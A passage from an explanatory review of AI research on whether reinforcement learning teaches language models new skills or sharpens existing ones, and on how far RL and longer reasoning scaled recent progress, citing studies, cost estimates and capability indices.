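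In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that longer, carefully controlled training can expand the range of problems a model solves. As one control, they reset the penalty for drifting from the base model so that it measured drift from a more recent version. Under the formula for ideal training, with a penalty strength of β = 0.2, one round multiplies the odds of a right solution by 148, which raises a success rate of one in 1,000 to about 13%. After a reset, a second round would raise it to 96%.

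Length alone is not enough, though, since coverage kept falling late in the training run that Yue and colleagues followed.

In a blog post, Setlur and Kumar of Carnegie Mellon University accept that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens existing abilities under common experimental conditions, where answers are shorter than about 8,000 tokens, the set of training problems is narrow, and only the final answer is rewarded. The easiest way to earn more reward is then to repeat a solution that has already worked, so the model's attempts become shorter and more alike.

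They think a model can discover new strategies in training when it learns to chain together skills it already has. Many models are better at checking an answer than at finding one. Suppose a model finds the right answer 20% of the time, and its checks accept 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If it keeps trying until an answer passes, it will end up with the right one 69% of the time. Attempts with more rounds of checking succeed more often, so training rewards them and the model's attempts grow longer, even if the base model would hardly ever have written such long ones.

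Pass@k doesn't measure how well a model picks out the right answer from its attempts. But a model that checks its work partway through can also solve problems that separate attempts would almost never solve. If a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right half the time, only one attempt in 1,024 succeeds. If the model could reliably check each step and redo the wrong ones, it would finish after trying about 20 individual steps, including the repeats.

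Setlur and Kumar also describe an experiment with dense rewards, which score progress within a solution as well as the final answer. The trained model solved many hard problems that its starting model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. Training with rewards for the final answer alone rarely produced solutions to such problems.

### Combining known skills

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has. They wrote 25 functions that change a string of letters. One removes repeated letters that stand next to each other, which turns "balloon" into "balon". Another adds the string's reverse to its end, which turns "balon" into "balonnolab". A third replaces vowels with numbers, which turns "balonnolab" into "b1l4nn4l1b". The order matters, because adding the reverse before removing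 the repeats would give "balonolab" instead of "balonnolab".

The functions had meaningless names such as "func_16", so a model could not guess what they did. In the first stage, Llama 3.1 8B solved problems that used one function, with the function's code in the prompt. The researchers kept the correct solutions, deleted the code from the prompts and fine-tuned the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to memorise each function. In the second stage, the prompts gave only the functions' names. The researchers tested the model on combinations of functions it had not practised combining.

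| Second-stage training | Accuracy with two functions | Accuracy with three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
| Imitating its own right solutions to two-function problems | 15% | At most 2.6% |
| Reinforcement learning on two-function problems | 64% | 27% |

Reinforcement learning on two-function problems also raised accuracy with four functions from about 1% to 15%.

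The model trained on single functions got about 90% of single-function problems right. If it could have applied one function after another, it would have solved about 81% of two-function problems (90% of 90%), so its main weakness was in combining functions. Its wrong answers to three-function problems support this. Before practising combinations, the model ignored the combination altogether in more than half of its answers. After practising, it never did this, and its most common mistake was applying a single function wrongly.

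On the hardest problems, the coverage results were the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found. With five functions, the trained model's lead over its starting point grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 points with 1,024 attempts. Its lead shrank as attempts increased on problems with one or two functions, as in the earlier studies. A test that mixes easy and hard problems could therefore hide a gain on the hard ones.

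The benefit also carried over to Countdown, a puzzle in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target, as in 95 + 18 − 14 = 99. A model that had learned the basics of Countdown solved about 17% of puzzles with three numbers. After reinforcement learning on combinations of string functions, it solved 35%. A model that had practised combining string functions but had never learned the basics of Countdown failed completely.

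The first stage may have created part of the problem, since training on 116,000 examples with one function each could have made the model tend to apply only one. Llama could probably already apply two functions in turn when it could see their code, so reinforcement learning may have partly restored an ability that the fine-tuning had suppressed. But if the model had only needed to recover that ability, imitating its own correct solutions should have helped more than it did.

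In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) pretrained a small transformer on chains of simple symbol-rewriting steps, then used reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers. The model first got better at the single steps, then began to merge several steps into valid, reusable shortcuts. A model trained to imitate its own correct answers produced many invalid shortcuts along with valid ones. Reinforcement learning concentrated more on the valid ones, perhaps because it also makes failed attempts less likely.

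They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B on a task about simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model could find short, valid solutions in 16 attempts that it had rarely found in 1,024 attempts before. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) report in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained on Countdown also learned when to use some calculation patterns that the researchers had kept out of training.

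### Whether practising single steps is enough

Training might also let models solve long problems just by making each step more reliable. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four artificial systems of algebra. One system combines three-letter groups by adding the letters' positions in the alphabet, counting A as 0 and returning to A after Z, so BCZ and CCB give DEA. The models practised only single operations, but the test problems needed two to five.

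If the success rate on each step rises from 30% to 70%, the chance of getting five steps in a row right rises from 0.24% to 17%. Wang and colleagues found that 22.6% of the problems the models had never solved in 128 attempts became solvable at least one time in eight, with an average success rate of about 60%. This is roughly what Patel's Believer predicted.

Wang and colleagues count this as a new ability, but that conclusion depends heavily on the limit of 128 attempts. A model that solves a problem in 0.24% of attempts has a 27% chance of solving it at least once in 128 attempts and a 92% chance in 1,024. The base model may therefore have been able to solve some of the problems they counted as unsolvable. The training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they had previously done well.

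In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) found that training models on single-step problems did little for their performance on longer ones, while training on sequences of steps improved both. The problems involved changing lists and other data structures. A single-step problem might ask the model to insert the number 4 into the list [1, 2, 3] at position 2, counting from zero, which gives [1, 2, 4, 3]. A longer problem might add two more steps, deleting the first number and then inserting a 5 at position 1, which gives [2, 5, 4, 3].

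The difference was greatest when a problem split into branches whose results the model then had to merge. All the models could do the individual steps almost perfectly, but the accuracy of the one that had practised only single steps soon fell to nearly zero as the problems grew. *OMEGA* (2025) reports a similar pattern in mathematics, where models that had mastered two skills separately nearly always failed when a problem needed both.

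Differences between the tasks may explain part of the disagreement. Wang and colleagues' problems repeat one kind of operation, so a model that can do one step has little else to learn. The harder problems used by He and colleagues also require the model to switch between operations and keep track of earlier results. But even when the problems used by He and colleagues only repeated insertions, practice on single steps gave small gains on long sequences.

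Practice on combined problems can also fail if the problems are too hard at the start. In *Select and Improve* (2026), a model had to chain together three to five algebra problems. If its earlier supervised training had included two-part examples, reinforcement learning extended the skill to longer chains. Without those examples, the model did not improve, although it could do each part. The paper describes this result as in tension with Yuan and colleagues' findings. But Yuan's model practised on two-function problems that it could sometimes solve, whereas chains of three to five parts may have been too hard to produce any correct answers to reward.

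### Help from a teacher

Cai and colleagues address problems a model can't solve by showing it a few solutions. In each of three rounds, the model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts it needs. They choose ten that it solves only after more than 32 attempts and ten that seem slightly too hard for it. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, the student model learns to imitate them, and reinforcement learning then continues on problems of suitable difficulty.

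The researchers tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. It raised average pass@256 on MATH-500 and two years of the AIME competition by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models had failed to solve a combined total of 538 problems in 256 attempts at each, and after training they could solve 226 of those. But the number of unsolved problems fell only to 350, because the models could no longer solve 38 problems that they had solved before.

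Some of the starting scores look suspiciously low. One of the five models, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, had already learned from R1's reasoning, but it solved 16.7% of the 2024 AIME problems when given 256 attempts at each, while Llama 3.1 8B, which is not a reasoning model, solved 53.3%. A test condition, such as a limit on answer length, may have cut the DeepSeek model's reasoning short. If so, some of its later gain could have come from learning to finish its answers sooner. Lucky guesses could also account for some of the successes on AIME, as in Yue and colleagues' study.

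The teacher's solutions also gave the model outside information, and Yue and colleagues had already found that distillation can widen coverage. Cai and colleagues showed that a small amount of teaching combined with reinforcement learning can expand what a model solves. They did not compare their method with imitation of the same solutions alone, so their results don't show how much each part contributed.

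### Reinforcement learning early in pretraining

Bansal and colleagues suspected that sharpening might come from the usual order of training. They pretrained a model with 1 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them from mathematical text, and saved copies along the way. Then they trained the copies by reinforcement learning, with or without supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions first.

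A copy trained on only 4 billion tokens improved from about 2% to 18% on GSM8K, a set of math word problems. Pass@1 and pass@32 both rose when reinforcement learning came directly after pretraining, but when it came after supervised fine-tuning, pass@1 rose and pass@32 fell. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the supervised stage limits a model's exploration.

This is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems. A model that solves a problem 2% of the time already has a 48% chance of solving it at least once in 32 attempts, so sharpening alone could raise pass@32 substantially. Yue and colleagues used up to 1,024 attempts and found sharpening even in models that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Some of Bansal and colleagues' runs from the earliest copies also failed to improve, depending on the random seed, and the reported averages exclude those runs.

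Supervised training did not always narrow the model's range either. With all the worked solutions the researchers had, an average of 23 per problem, supervised training alone beat reinforcement learning when the model was allowed 8 or 32 attempts at each problem. The model learned more varied approaches from these solutions than from its own attempts.

On MATH, a harder set of competition problems, reinforcement learning directly after pretraining worked less well. A model with four times as many parameters started with a higher score but gained no more from the training. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical and reasoning text to the smaller model's pretraining made its gain much larger. At this scale, the gain from reinforcement learning depended more on the content of the pretraining data than on the size of the model.

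### What the base model must already contain

Useful reasoning habits seem to matter as well as subject knowledge. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reviews several studies of what makes a base model ready for reinforcement learning. In one, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) identified four helpful habits: checking work, backtracking from mistakes, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Models without these habits gained less from the same training. Further pretraining on text with many examples of them let a model that had stopped improving make progress again.

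Charlie Zhang, Graham Neubig and Xiang Yue (2025) found that the gains from reinforcement learning depend on whether the tasks are near the edge of what a model can already do. They also studied mid-training, a stage of training on chosen data between pretraining and post-training. Moving part of a fixed compute budget to this stage substantially improved how well the results of reinforcement learning carried over to new problems.

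Developers therefore need to know which base models are ready for reinforcement learning, and pretraining loss is not a reliable guide. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that "coverage", the probability that a base model gives to good answers, determines how well later training and search will work, and that loss alone does not.

Two models can have the same average loss on right solutions but solve different numbers of problems when given many attempts. For example, if each problem has one right solution, one model might give every right solution a probability of 1%, while another gives 50% to the right solutions of half the problems and 0.02% to the rest. Both have an average loss of 4.6 nats per right solution. But in 256 attempts per problem, the first model would solve about 92% of the problems and the second about 53%. Reinforcement learning would therefore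 have right solutions to reward on nearly all the problems with the first model, but on only about half with the second.

Accuracy before reinforcement learning can mislead in a similar way. Qu cites Kang and colleagues (2025), who found that models with higher scores after supervised fine-tuning sometimes ended up worse after reinforcement learning. Success over many attempts predicted performance after reinforcement learning much better. Training a model until it reliably gives one good answer may remove the variety that reinforcement learning needs.

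### Three kinds of starting point

Qu argues that whether reinforcement learning creates abilities depends on what the base model can do with the task. To predict the outcome, Qu proposes measuring how often the base model produces a complete solution and how well it performs each necessary step separately.

When the model can do both, training makes existing solutions more common, and most of the improvement shows up in the first few attempts. Qu thinks this describes the tasks on which base models catch up with trained ones.

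When a model can do the individual steps of a problem but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can teach the combination if the model sometimes succeeds by chance. Otherwise, the model needs easier problems, worked examples or rewards for partial progress.

A task is acquisition-limited when the model can't do some of its steps. Practice at combining steps won't help much until the model has learned the missing ones through more pretraining, supervised examples or distillation.

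Qu tested this account with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds three to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applying F to 48271 gives 82714, and applying G to that gives 12714. The test problems used two to four operations in a row and always included both F and G. Qu gave three small models different supervised training, then trained each with reinforcement learning for 150 updates. The table shows their accuracy in one attempt before and after reinforcement learning.

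| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma 3 1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 mixed sequences | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 mixed sequences | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 mixed sequences | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

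All three models that had learned F and G separately could do each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a test problem before reinforcement learning. Only one of them, Gemma, improved with it. Qu later found that Gemma had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts each, and these few lucky successes were apparently enough to get learning started.

The experiments provide stronger evidence that occasional success matters than they do for the division into three cases. Two of the models that had learned both operations did no better than those that had learned only F. The models that had seen G only within mixed sequences could hardly ever do it on its own, but they still improved. Qu acknowledges that the tests don't show whether measuring individual steps improves predictions beyond measuring complete solutions. The tests also used models with fewer than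 2 billion parameters and a task with two operations, while a real mathematical problem can be broken into steps in many ways.

### Whether a new combination is a new ability

Yuan and colleagues point out that cognitive scientists count combined skills as new skills. The 25 functions in their study can form nearly ten million different chains of five, and a model that has learned to combine them can attempt chains it has never seen. Someone who believes in sharpening could argue that a new arrangement of old skills is not new, but by that standard hardly anything a person learns after childhood would count as new, and neither would any computer program, since every program combines a small set of basic instructions.

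A better test is whether the earlier model could have done the task in a practical number of attempts. By this test, Yuan and colleagues' results on their hardest problems are fairly strong evidence of a new ability, because the trained model's lead kept growing up to 1,024 attempts. The evidence is weaker for problems where the base model had only 128 attempts and failed them all.

It is hard to distinguish eliciting an ability from teaching it when a small number of examples makes a large difference. In Qu's experiment, Qwen3-1.7B failed all 64 attempts at every test problem, and reinforcement learning alone did not help. Training on 100 mixed sequences raised its success rate from zero to 6.4%, before any reinforcement learning. So little training could have only elicited an ability the model already had, although the earlier failures suggest that it taught the model something new.

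These experiments are good evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills in ways that were out of its practical reach, but much weaker evidence that it can teach a skill the model lacks entirely. Models that had never learned G did not discover it, and practice with strings did not help a model that did not know the basics of Countdown. Yuan and colleagues leave open whether reinforcement learning on a larger scale could teach basic skills too. If it can't, what it can add will depend on the skills learned in earlier training, although the number of possible combinations could still be enormous.

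All this evidence comes from open models with at most about 12 billion parameters, mostly on artificial tasks and sometimes after only 100 or 150 updates. The leading companies train far larger models and seldom publish the details. Their training may well include the varied problems and long answers that Setlur and Kumar think lead to discovery. But their base models were also trained on much more text, which gives reinforcement learning more existing ability to sharpen.

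Outsiders can't settle the question for these systems by comparing pass@k, because they usually can't get the base model. Pachocki describes models that began to solve open mathematical problems after more than a year of failed attempts, which looks like wider coverage. But those models also had a lower pretraining loss than their predecessors, so reinforcement learning may not be the cause.

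## How much recent progress came from cheap scaling of reinforcement learning and thinking time

The reasoning models that appeared from late 2024 used extra compute once in training, for reinforcement learning (RL), and again on every question, because they write much longer chains of thought before they answer. In the autumn of 2025, Toby Ord argued that most of the gains had come from the longer chains, and that developers could afford to scale up RL only because they had started from almost none. If he is right, progress should slow as both uses of compute become expensive.

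### Better answers or longer ones

To separate the two effects, Ord, in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its base. Using Epoch AI data, he plotted benchmark scores against the number of tokens each model wrote, with tokens on a logarithmic scale. The reasoning model's scores at different lengths lay close to a straight line, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of points.

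The older model scored slightly below that line. Ord attributed the vertical gap to better answers at equal length, and the rest of the increase, along the line, to longer answers.

| Benchmark | Points gained at equal length | Points gained from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (the hardest problems in the MATH set) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
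| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME competition) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

On MATH, the longest chains of thought were about 30 times as long as the older model's answers and cost about 30 times as much.

Anson Ho and Arden Berg, two researchers at Epoch AI, had used the same models and attributed about half the gain to RL and half to thinking time. They measured RL's contribution by turning off the reasoning model's thinking. But even in that mode, it wrote about twice as much as the older model, so part of the gain they credited to better answers came from the extra length.

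Ord's percentages are rough. A straight line can't continue past a score of 0% or 100%. He found that an S-shaped curve gives a less extreme split for the AIME test, though longer answers still account for most of the gain. He also compared only one pair of models, both from Anthropic. If the company improved the base model in other ways between the two releases, the gain from RL at equal length was even smaller than he estimated.

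Ord's split shows how much of the improvement a user has to pay for each time they use the model. It doesn't show the share of progress that RL did not cause, because, as Ord says, RL taught the model to use the longer chains. A user who won't pay for long answers loses 28 of the 34 points gained on MATH, however cheap the training was.

### How RL compares with thinking time

Later that month, in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord asked what would happen if developers kept scaling up RL. His main evidence is a chart that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. One half shows accuracy on AIME rising with RL compute, and the other shows accuracy rising with inference compute, the compute used to answer.

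Increasing inference compute a hundredfold raised o1's score from about 20% to about 80%, while increasing RL compute a hundredfold raised it only from about 33% to about 66%. The slope for RL is roughly half as steep, so going from 20% to 80% would take four tenfold increases in RL compute instead of two, or 10,000 times as much.

That figure is rounded. A gain of 33 points per hundredfold increase would give about 4,000 times. A second OpenAI chart, which covers the training of o1 and its successor o3, shows a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase. That would give about 7,000 times.

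By Ord's rule of thumb, ten times as much RL improves scores about as much as three times as much thinking. He checked this against later models. OpenAI used about ten times as much RL for o3 as for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1 to get the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many tokens as o3 to get the same scores on GPQA Diamond and SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence because Ord did not know how much RL OpenAI had used for it. He noted only that another tenfold increase would fit the pattern.

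He then compared RL with pretraining. Two earlier estimates suggest that it takes about 1,000 times the inference compute to match the gain from the roughly hundredfold rise in pretraining compute between GPT generations. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference, so matching that gain with RL would take six instead of three, or a million times the compute. This figure is fragile because one of the two earlier estimates came from board games, and any error in the slope of the o1 chart changes the number of tenfold increases, which greatly changes the result.

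It makes sense that RL would be inefficient, though, because pretraining gives a model feedback on every token, while a right-or-wrong reward gives it at most one bit of information after an answer that may run to thousands of tokens. Ord estimates that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as pretraining does.

### Why the first increases were cheap

Poor returns hardly matter if the spending is tiny. Ord suggests, as an illustration, that RL cost 1% as much as pretraining for o1 and 10% as much for o3. The table below extends these figures, with the cost of pretraining set to 1.

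| RL cost, before and after | Total training cost, before and after | Total cost multiplied by | Running costs at which the increase pays for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 → 0.1 | 1.01 → 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 → 1 | 1.1 → 2 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 → 10 | 2 → 11 | 5.5 | 14 |
| 10 → 100 | 11 → 101 | 9.2 | 135 |

Each row is a tenfold increase in RL and, by Ord's rule, brings the same benefit. The last column assumes that the developer uses this benefit to give equally good answers with a third of the tokens. Moving RL from 1 to 10 adds 9 times the cost of pretraining and cuts running costs by two-thirds, so it saves money only if running the model would otherwise cost more than 13.5 times as much as pretraining it. For the step from o1 to o3, the threshold would have been a hundredth of that.

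Ord thought that xAI had reached the third row. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 suggested that the company had used as much compute on RL as on pretraining. Another millionfold increase would require a million data centres the size of xAI's, which had 200,000 chips. Ord therefore expected one more jump in reasoning from a further tenfold increase in RL, and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In a revised version from November 2025, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he allowed for a "jump or two" from an increase of 10 or 100 times.

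Other companies may have had more room than xAI to scale up RL. DeepSeek's R1-Zero used 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Dylan Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, puts post-training at around 5% of pretraining compute for Alibaba's Qwen models and probably under 5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are outside estimates. A developer starting at 5% could increase RL compute twentyfold before it matched pretraining, and total training compute would not quite double.

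Kourabi and Patel also claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training and longer thinking, with no new pretraining. That would make Ord's comparisons between those models cleaner and show how much a company could gain while RL was cheap.

### How far better training changes the returns

In February 2026, Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replied that the evidence for the 10,000-fold figure was thin, because Ord had read the slopes from a few points on charts without numbers on the compute axis, and outsiders don't know the details of the training. The objection to the charts is only partly right. Ord's November version reproduces an OpenAI chart with relative numbers, which confirms that each half covers a hundredfold increase, and he doesn't need absolute amounts to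 compare slopes. But the chart still shows only one model on one kind of test.

Epoch AI's stronger point is that a better training method could make the curve steeper. OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and companies have since built better and more varied training tasks. If a new method doubled the slope, the rise from 20% to 80% would take a 100-fold increase in RL instead of a 10,000-fold one, and the equivalent of a new GPT generation would take a 1,000-fold increase instead of a million-fold one. A method that needed a third of the compute at every point would shift the curve without making it steeper, so the next tenfold increase would improve performance no more than before.

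The best public evidence on how much the method matters comes from Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*. They spent more than 400,000 hours of chip time comparing ways to train models on mathematics problems, and combined the best choices into a recipe called ScaleRL. They describe the results of a training run with an S-shaped curve:

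R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the model's average success rate on problems held back from training, R₀ is its starting rate and C is the RL compute used so far. A is the ceiling that the success rate approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

With B at about 2, as in some of the ScaleRL runs, going from 20% to 80% of the way to the ceiling takes four times the compute. Another fourfold increase brings the model to about 98%, and beyond that, extra compute adds almost nothing. In their largest test, on a model with 8 billion parameters, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours of a run and closely predicted the result at 100,000.

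This curve starts much steeper than Ord's and ends much flatter. The two are hard to compare, because Khatri and colleagues left out the earliest part of training and covered less than a hundredfold increase in compute. They kept the model and the set of problems fixed within each run, whereas OpenAI may have changed the problems, the method or the permitted length of answers between o1 and o3. A long, steady climb could therefore contain several shorter curves, each with a higher ceiling than the last.

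Small details of the method could raise the ceiling. Developers usually run one program to generate answers and another to update the weights, and rounding makes the two programs assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. When Khatri and colleagues used more precise numbers in the model's final layer, the ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. Using a bigger model, Llama 4 Scout, also raised it, and that model overtook the smaller model's performance with a sixth of the smaller model's RL compute. Some methods that looked best in short runs did worse in long ones.

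The recipe therefore matters a great deal, as Epoch AI argues. It compared ScaleRL with GRPO and found that ScaleRL's slope was more than twice as steep, though at much smaller scales than OpenAI's. But the ceilings also support Ord's view that adding compute alone stops working. To keep improving performance, a developer also has to change the model, the problems or the method. The Scout result suggests that pretraining is one way to do this, so the returns to RL depend partly on the size of the base model.

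More recent work shows that the results of much larger runs are hard to predict. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that the S-shaped curve and a straight line on a logarithmic scale both fitted the training data almost perfectly. The plateau usually appears so late that most researchers can't afford the compute to reach it. Forecasts were reliable up to about twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning. Forecasts for ten times the compute are much riskier, and those for a million times are little more than guesses.

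### Whether thinking stays expensive

Epoch AI largely accepts Ord's other claim, that the benefits of RL come mainly through longer answers. It adds that RL lets models do tasks that no amount of thinking would have let them do before, though these harder tasks also tend to need more steps. But it disputes that the cost of longer answers will last.

In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. Epoch AI's very rough range for the fall in the cost of a fixed capability is 5 to 10 times a year. Costs are falling partly because of better chips, smaller models trained to imitate larger ones, and models that reason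 more concisely. *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference* estimates that efficiency improves by 3 to 10 times a year, excluding the effects of hardware and competition between sellers.

At Epoch AI's rates, falling prices would cancel out a hundredfold rise in the cost of an answer in two to three years. Companies that want the newest abilities would still pay full price when they first appear, so the savings go to people who want last year's abilities. Epoch AI also warns that prices may be falling more slowly in practice than on benchmarks, because small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on tests and tend to be more brittle elsewhere.

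The two accounts overlap. RL let o3 match o1 with a third of the tokens, which cut the cost of the same ability to a third. That saving is part of the fall in costs that Epoch AI describes. If RL becomes too expensive to scale further, it will contribute less to that fall.

Another reply, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, questions whether longer answers mean higher costs. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that a bigger task takes a person longer too. If an AI system takes on a job twice as long and uses twice as many tokens, its cost relative to human labour stays the same. It gets closer to not being worth using only if its cost rises as a share of the human cost. Redwood suspected that most progress in 2025 came from systems doing longer tasks at a similar share of the human cost, but the charts in the post used invented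 data.

A later post from Redwood Research measured what leading models cost compared with people on tasks at each model's time horizon. METR defines this horizon as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The models cost roughly 3% as much as a person, and this share had not risen as they improved. The figure counts only successful attempts. If failures cost as much as successes, including them would double it to about 6%, which still leaves a lot of room to spend more before models cost as much as people.

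Ord had proposed much the same test. If time horizons and costs both triple each year, AI systems stay equally competitive with people. If costs grow faster than time horizons, the newest systems become less competitive. He suspected costs were growing faster, though he later called his evidence from METR's limited data weak and noisy. Redwood Research's figure is evidence against this for METR's tasks, which are mostly the kind of work that developers have trained their models to do.

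### Whether progress has slowed

In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), a February Q&A on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ord expected "a bit of slowdown" that year and "appreciable slowing in 2027+". He thought companies could still increase RL about tenfold before it matched pretraining, and then perhaps tenfold again, because GPT-4.5 had shown that they could afford training runs of that size. After that, he expected compute to remain important but to matter about half as much as it had since 2020.

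One way to test this is with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from nearly 40 benchmarks into one score, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on the index and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* reports that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards.

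The earlier rate of progress is uncertain. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with a range from 114.6 to 132.7, which is wider than two years of progress at the earlier rate. RL and longer thinking may explain much of the faster trend, but they probably don't explain its beginning, because the estimated turning point came five months before OpenAI released the first version of o1.

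The largest gain among OpenAI's models came between GPT-4o, which scored 129.8 in November 2024, and o1, which scored 142.3 a month later. Scores then rose to 146.8 for o3 and 150 for GPT-5. If all of these models share a base model, the first move to long chains of thought added about 12 points, while each later step, which Ord associates with ten times more RL, added 3 to 5. The later steps were only about four months apart, however, so they still amounted to 10 to 14 points a year.

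Using more compute for RL did not reliably put a company ahead. Grok 4 scored 147.4, slightly less than OpenAI's o3-pro from the month before and only about a point more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. If the outside estimates are right, xAI had used at least 20 times as much compute for RL as Google had, relative to pretraining. Google's Gemini 3 Pro took the lead in November 2025 with 154. Kourabi and Patel think that Google still used little compute for RL compared with its rivals and that it had gained a lot from larger pretraining.

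A more detailed analysis, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026), found faster progress on three of four measures. Two separate lines fit the data best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Ord's account would predict such a jump from a sudden increase in thinking time. The faster improvement that followed, which he expects to slow, is harder for him to explain without continued growth in RL or inference.

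The fourth measure, based on a test called WeirdML V2, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools, unlike in the tasks that companies have concentrated on in RL. The data also covered only about a year before reasoning models, which might have hidden a change. The three measures that did show acceleration rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord similarly argues that benchmarks now overstate progress on work that developers can't easily check or don't train for.

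So far, the index shows no slowdown in 2026. In September, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167, a gain of 17 points over GPT-5 in 13 months, or about 16 points a year. That same month, it published an estimate of 14 points a year for the trend since September 2024. This is only weak evidence against Ord, because he had said that any slowing in 2026 might be slight, and his main forecast is for 2027 and later.

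Even then, a steady index would not settle the matter. OpenAI's pretraining loss has fallen faster since early 2026, so the latest gains may owe less to RL than those of 2025 did. Ord had expected companies to return to pretraining once RL stopped being cheap. He also allows that entirely new ways of using compute could keep progress going after the current ones run out. A company can keep a benchmark score rising for some time by spending more on every answer, so a fairer test of his argument would compare the cost of the newest abilities with the cost of human work.

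## How much progress came from better methods and data rather than scale

Besides using reinforcement learning, longer thinking and larger models, developers have made progress by cleaning up their training text, redesigning the networks, giving models tools and training small models on the output of large ones. Some sceptics think most of these other changes are easy improvements that developers can make only once. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Dwarkesh Patel (2026) doubted that models had become much better at learning from each example, and thought that developers had mostly widened and improved the data.

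If he is right, gains should be largest on the tasks that developers trained for, and they should run out as developers use up the good text and the obvious fixes. If models have instead gained more general capacity, they should also improve at tasks that nobody had in mind during training. Proponents of scaling expect better methods to bring little unless compute grows too.

### Converting improvements into compute

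Researchers compare techniques such as better prompts and cleaner datasets by estimating how much extra training compute would give the same improvement. Suppose a model trained with 10^23 operations scores 40% on a test, and a new technique raises its score to 55%. If reaching 55% without the technique would have taken 5×10^23 operations, the technique has a compute-equivalent gain of 5.

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, estimated this gain for a range of techniques that developers apply after pretraining. One was Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that had learned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3 on some tests, and GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain on those tests was more than 20. These are some of their results:

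| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of an answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools (Toolformer) | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Same |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| Scaffolding, or software that lets a model split up a task and retry (LATS) | Over 10 on short programs | None | 80 times |
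| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Over 26 on a mathematics test | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model's explanations | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Same |
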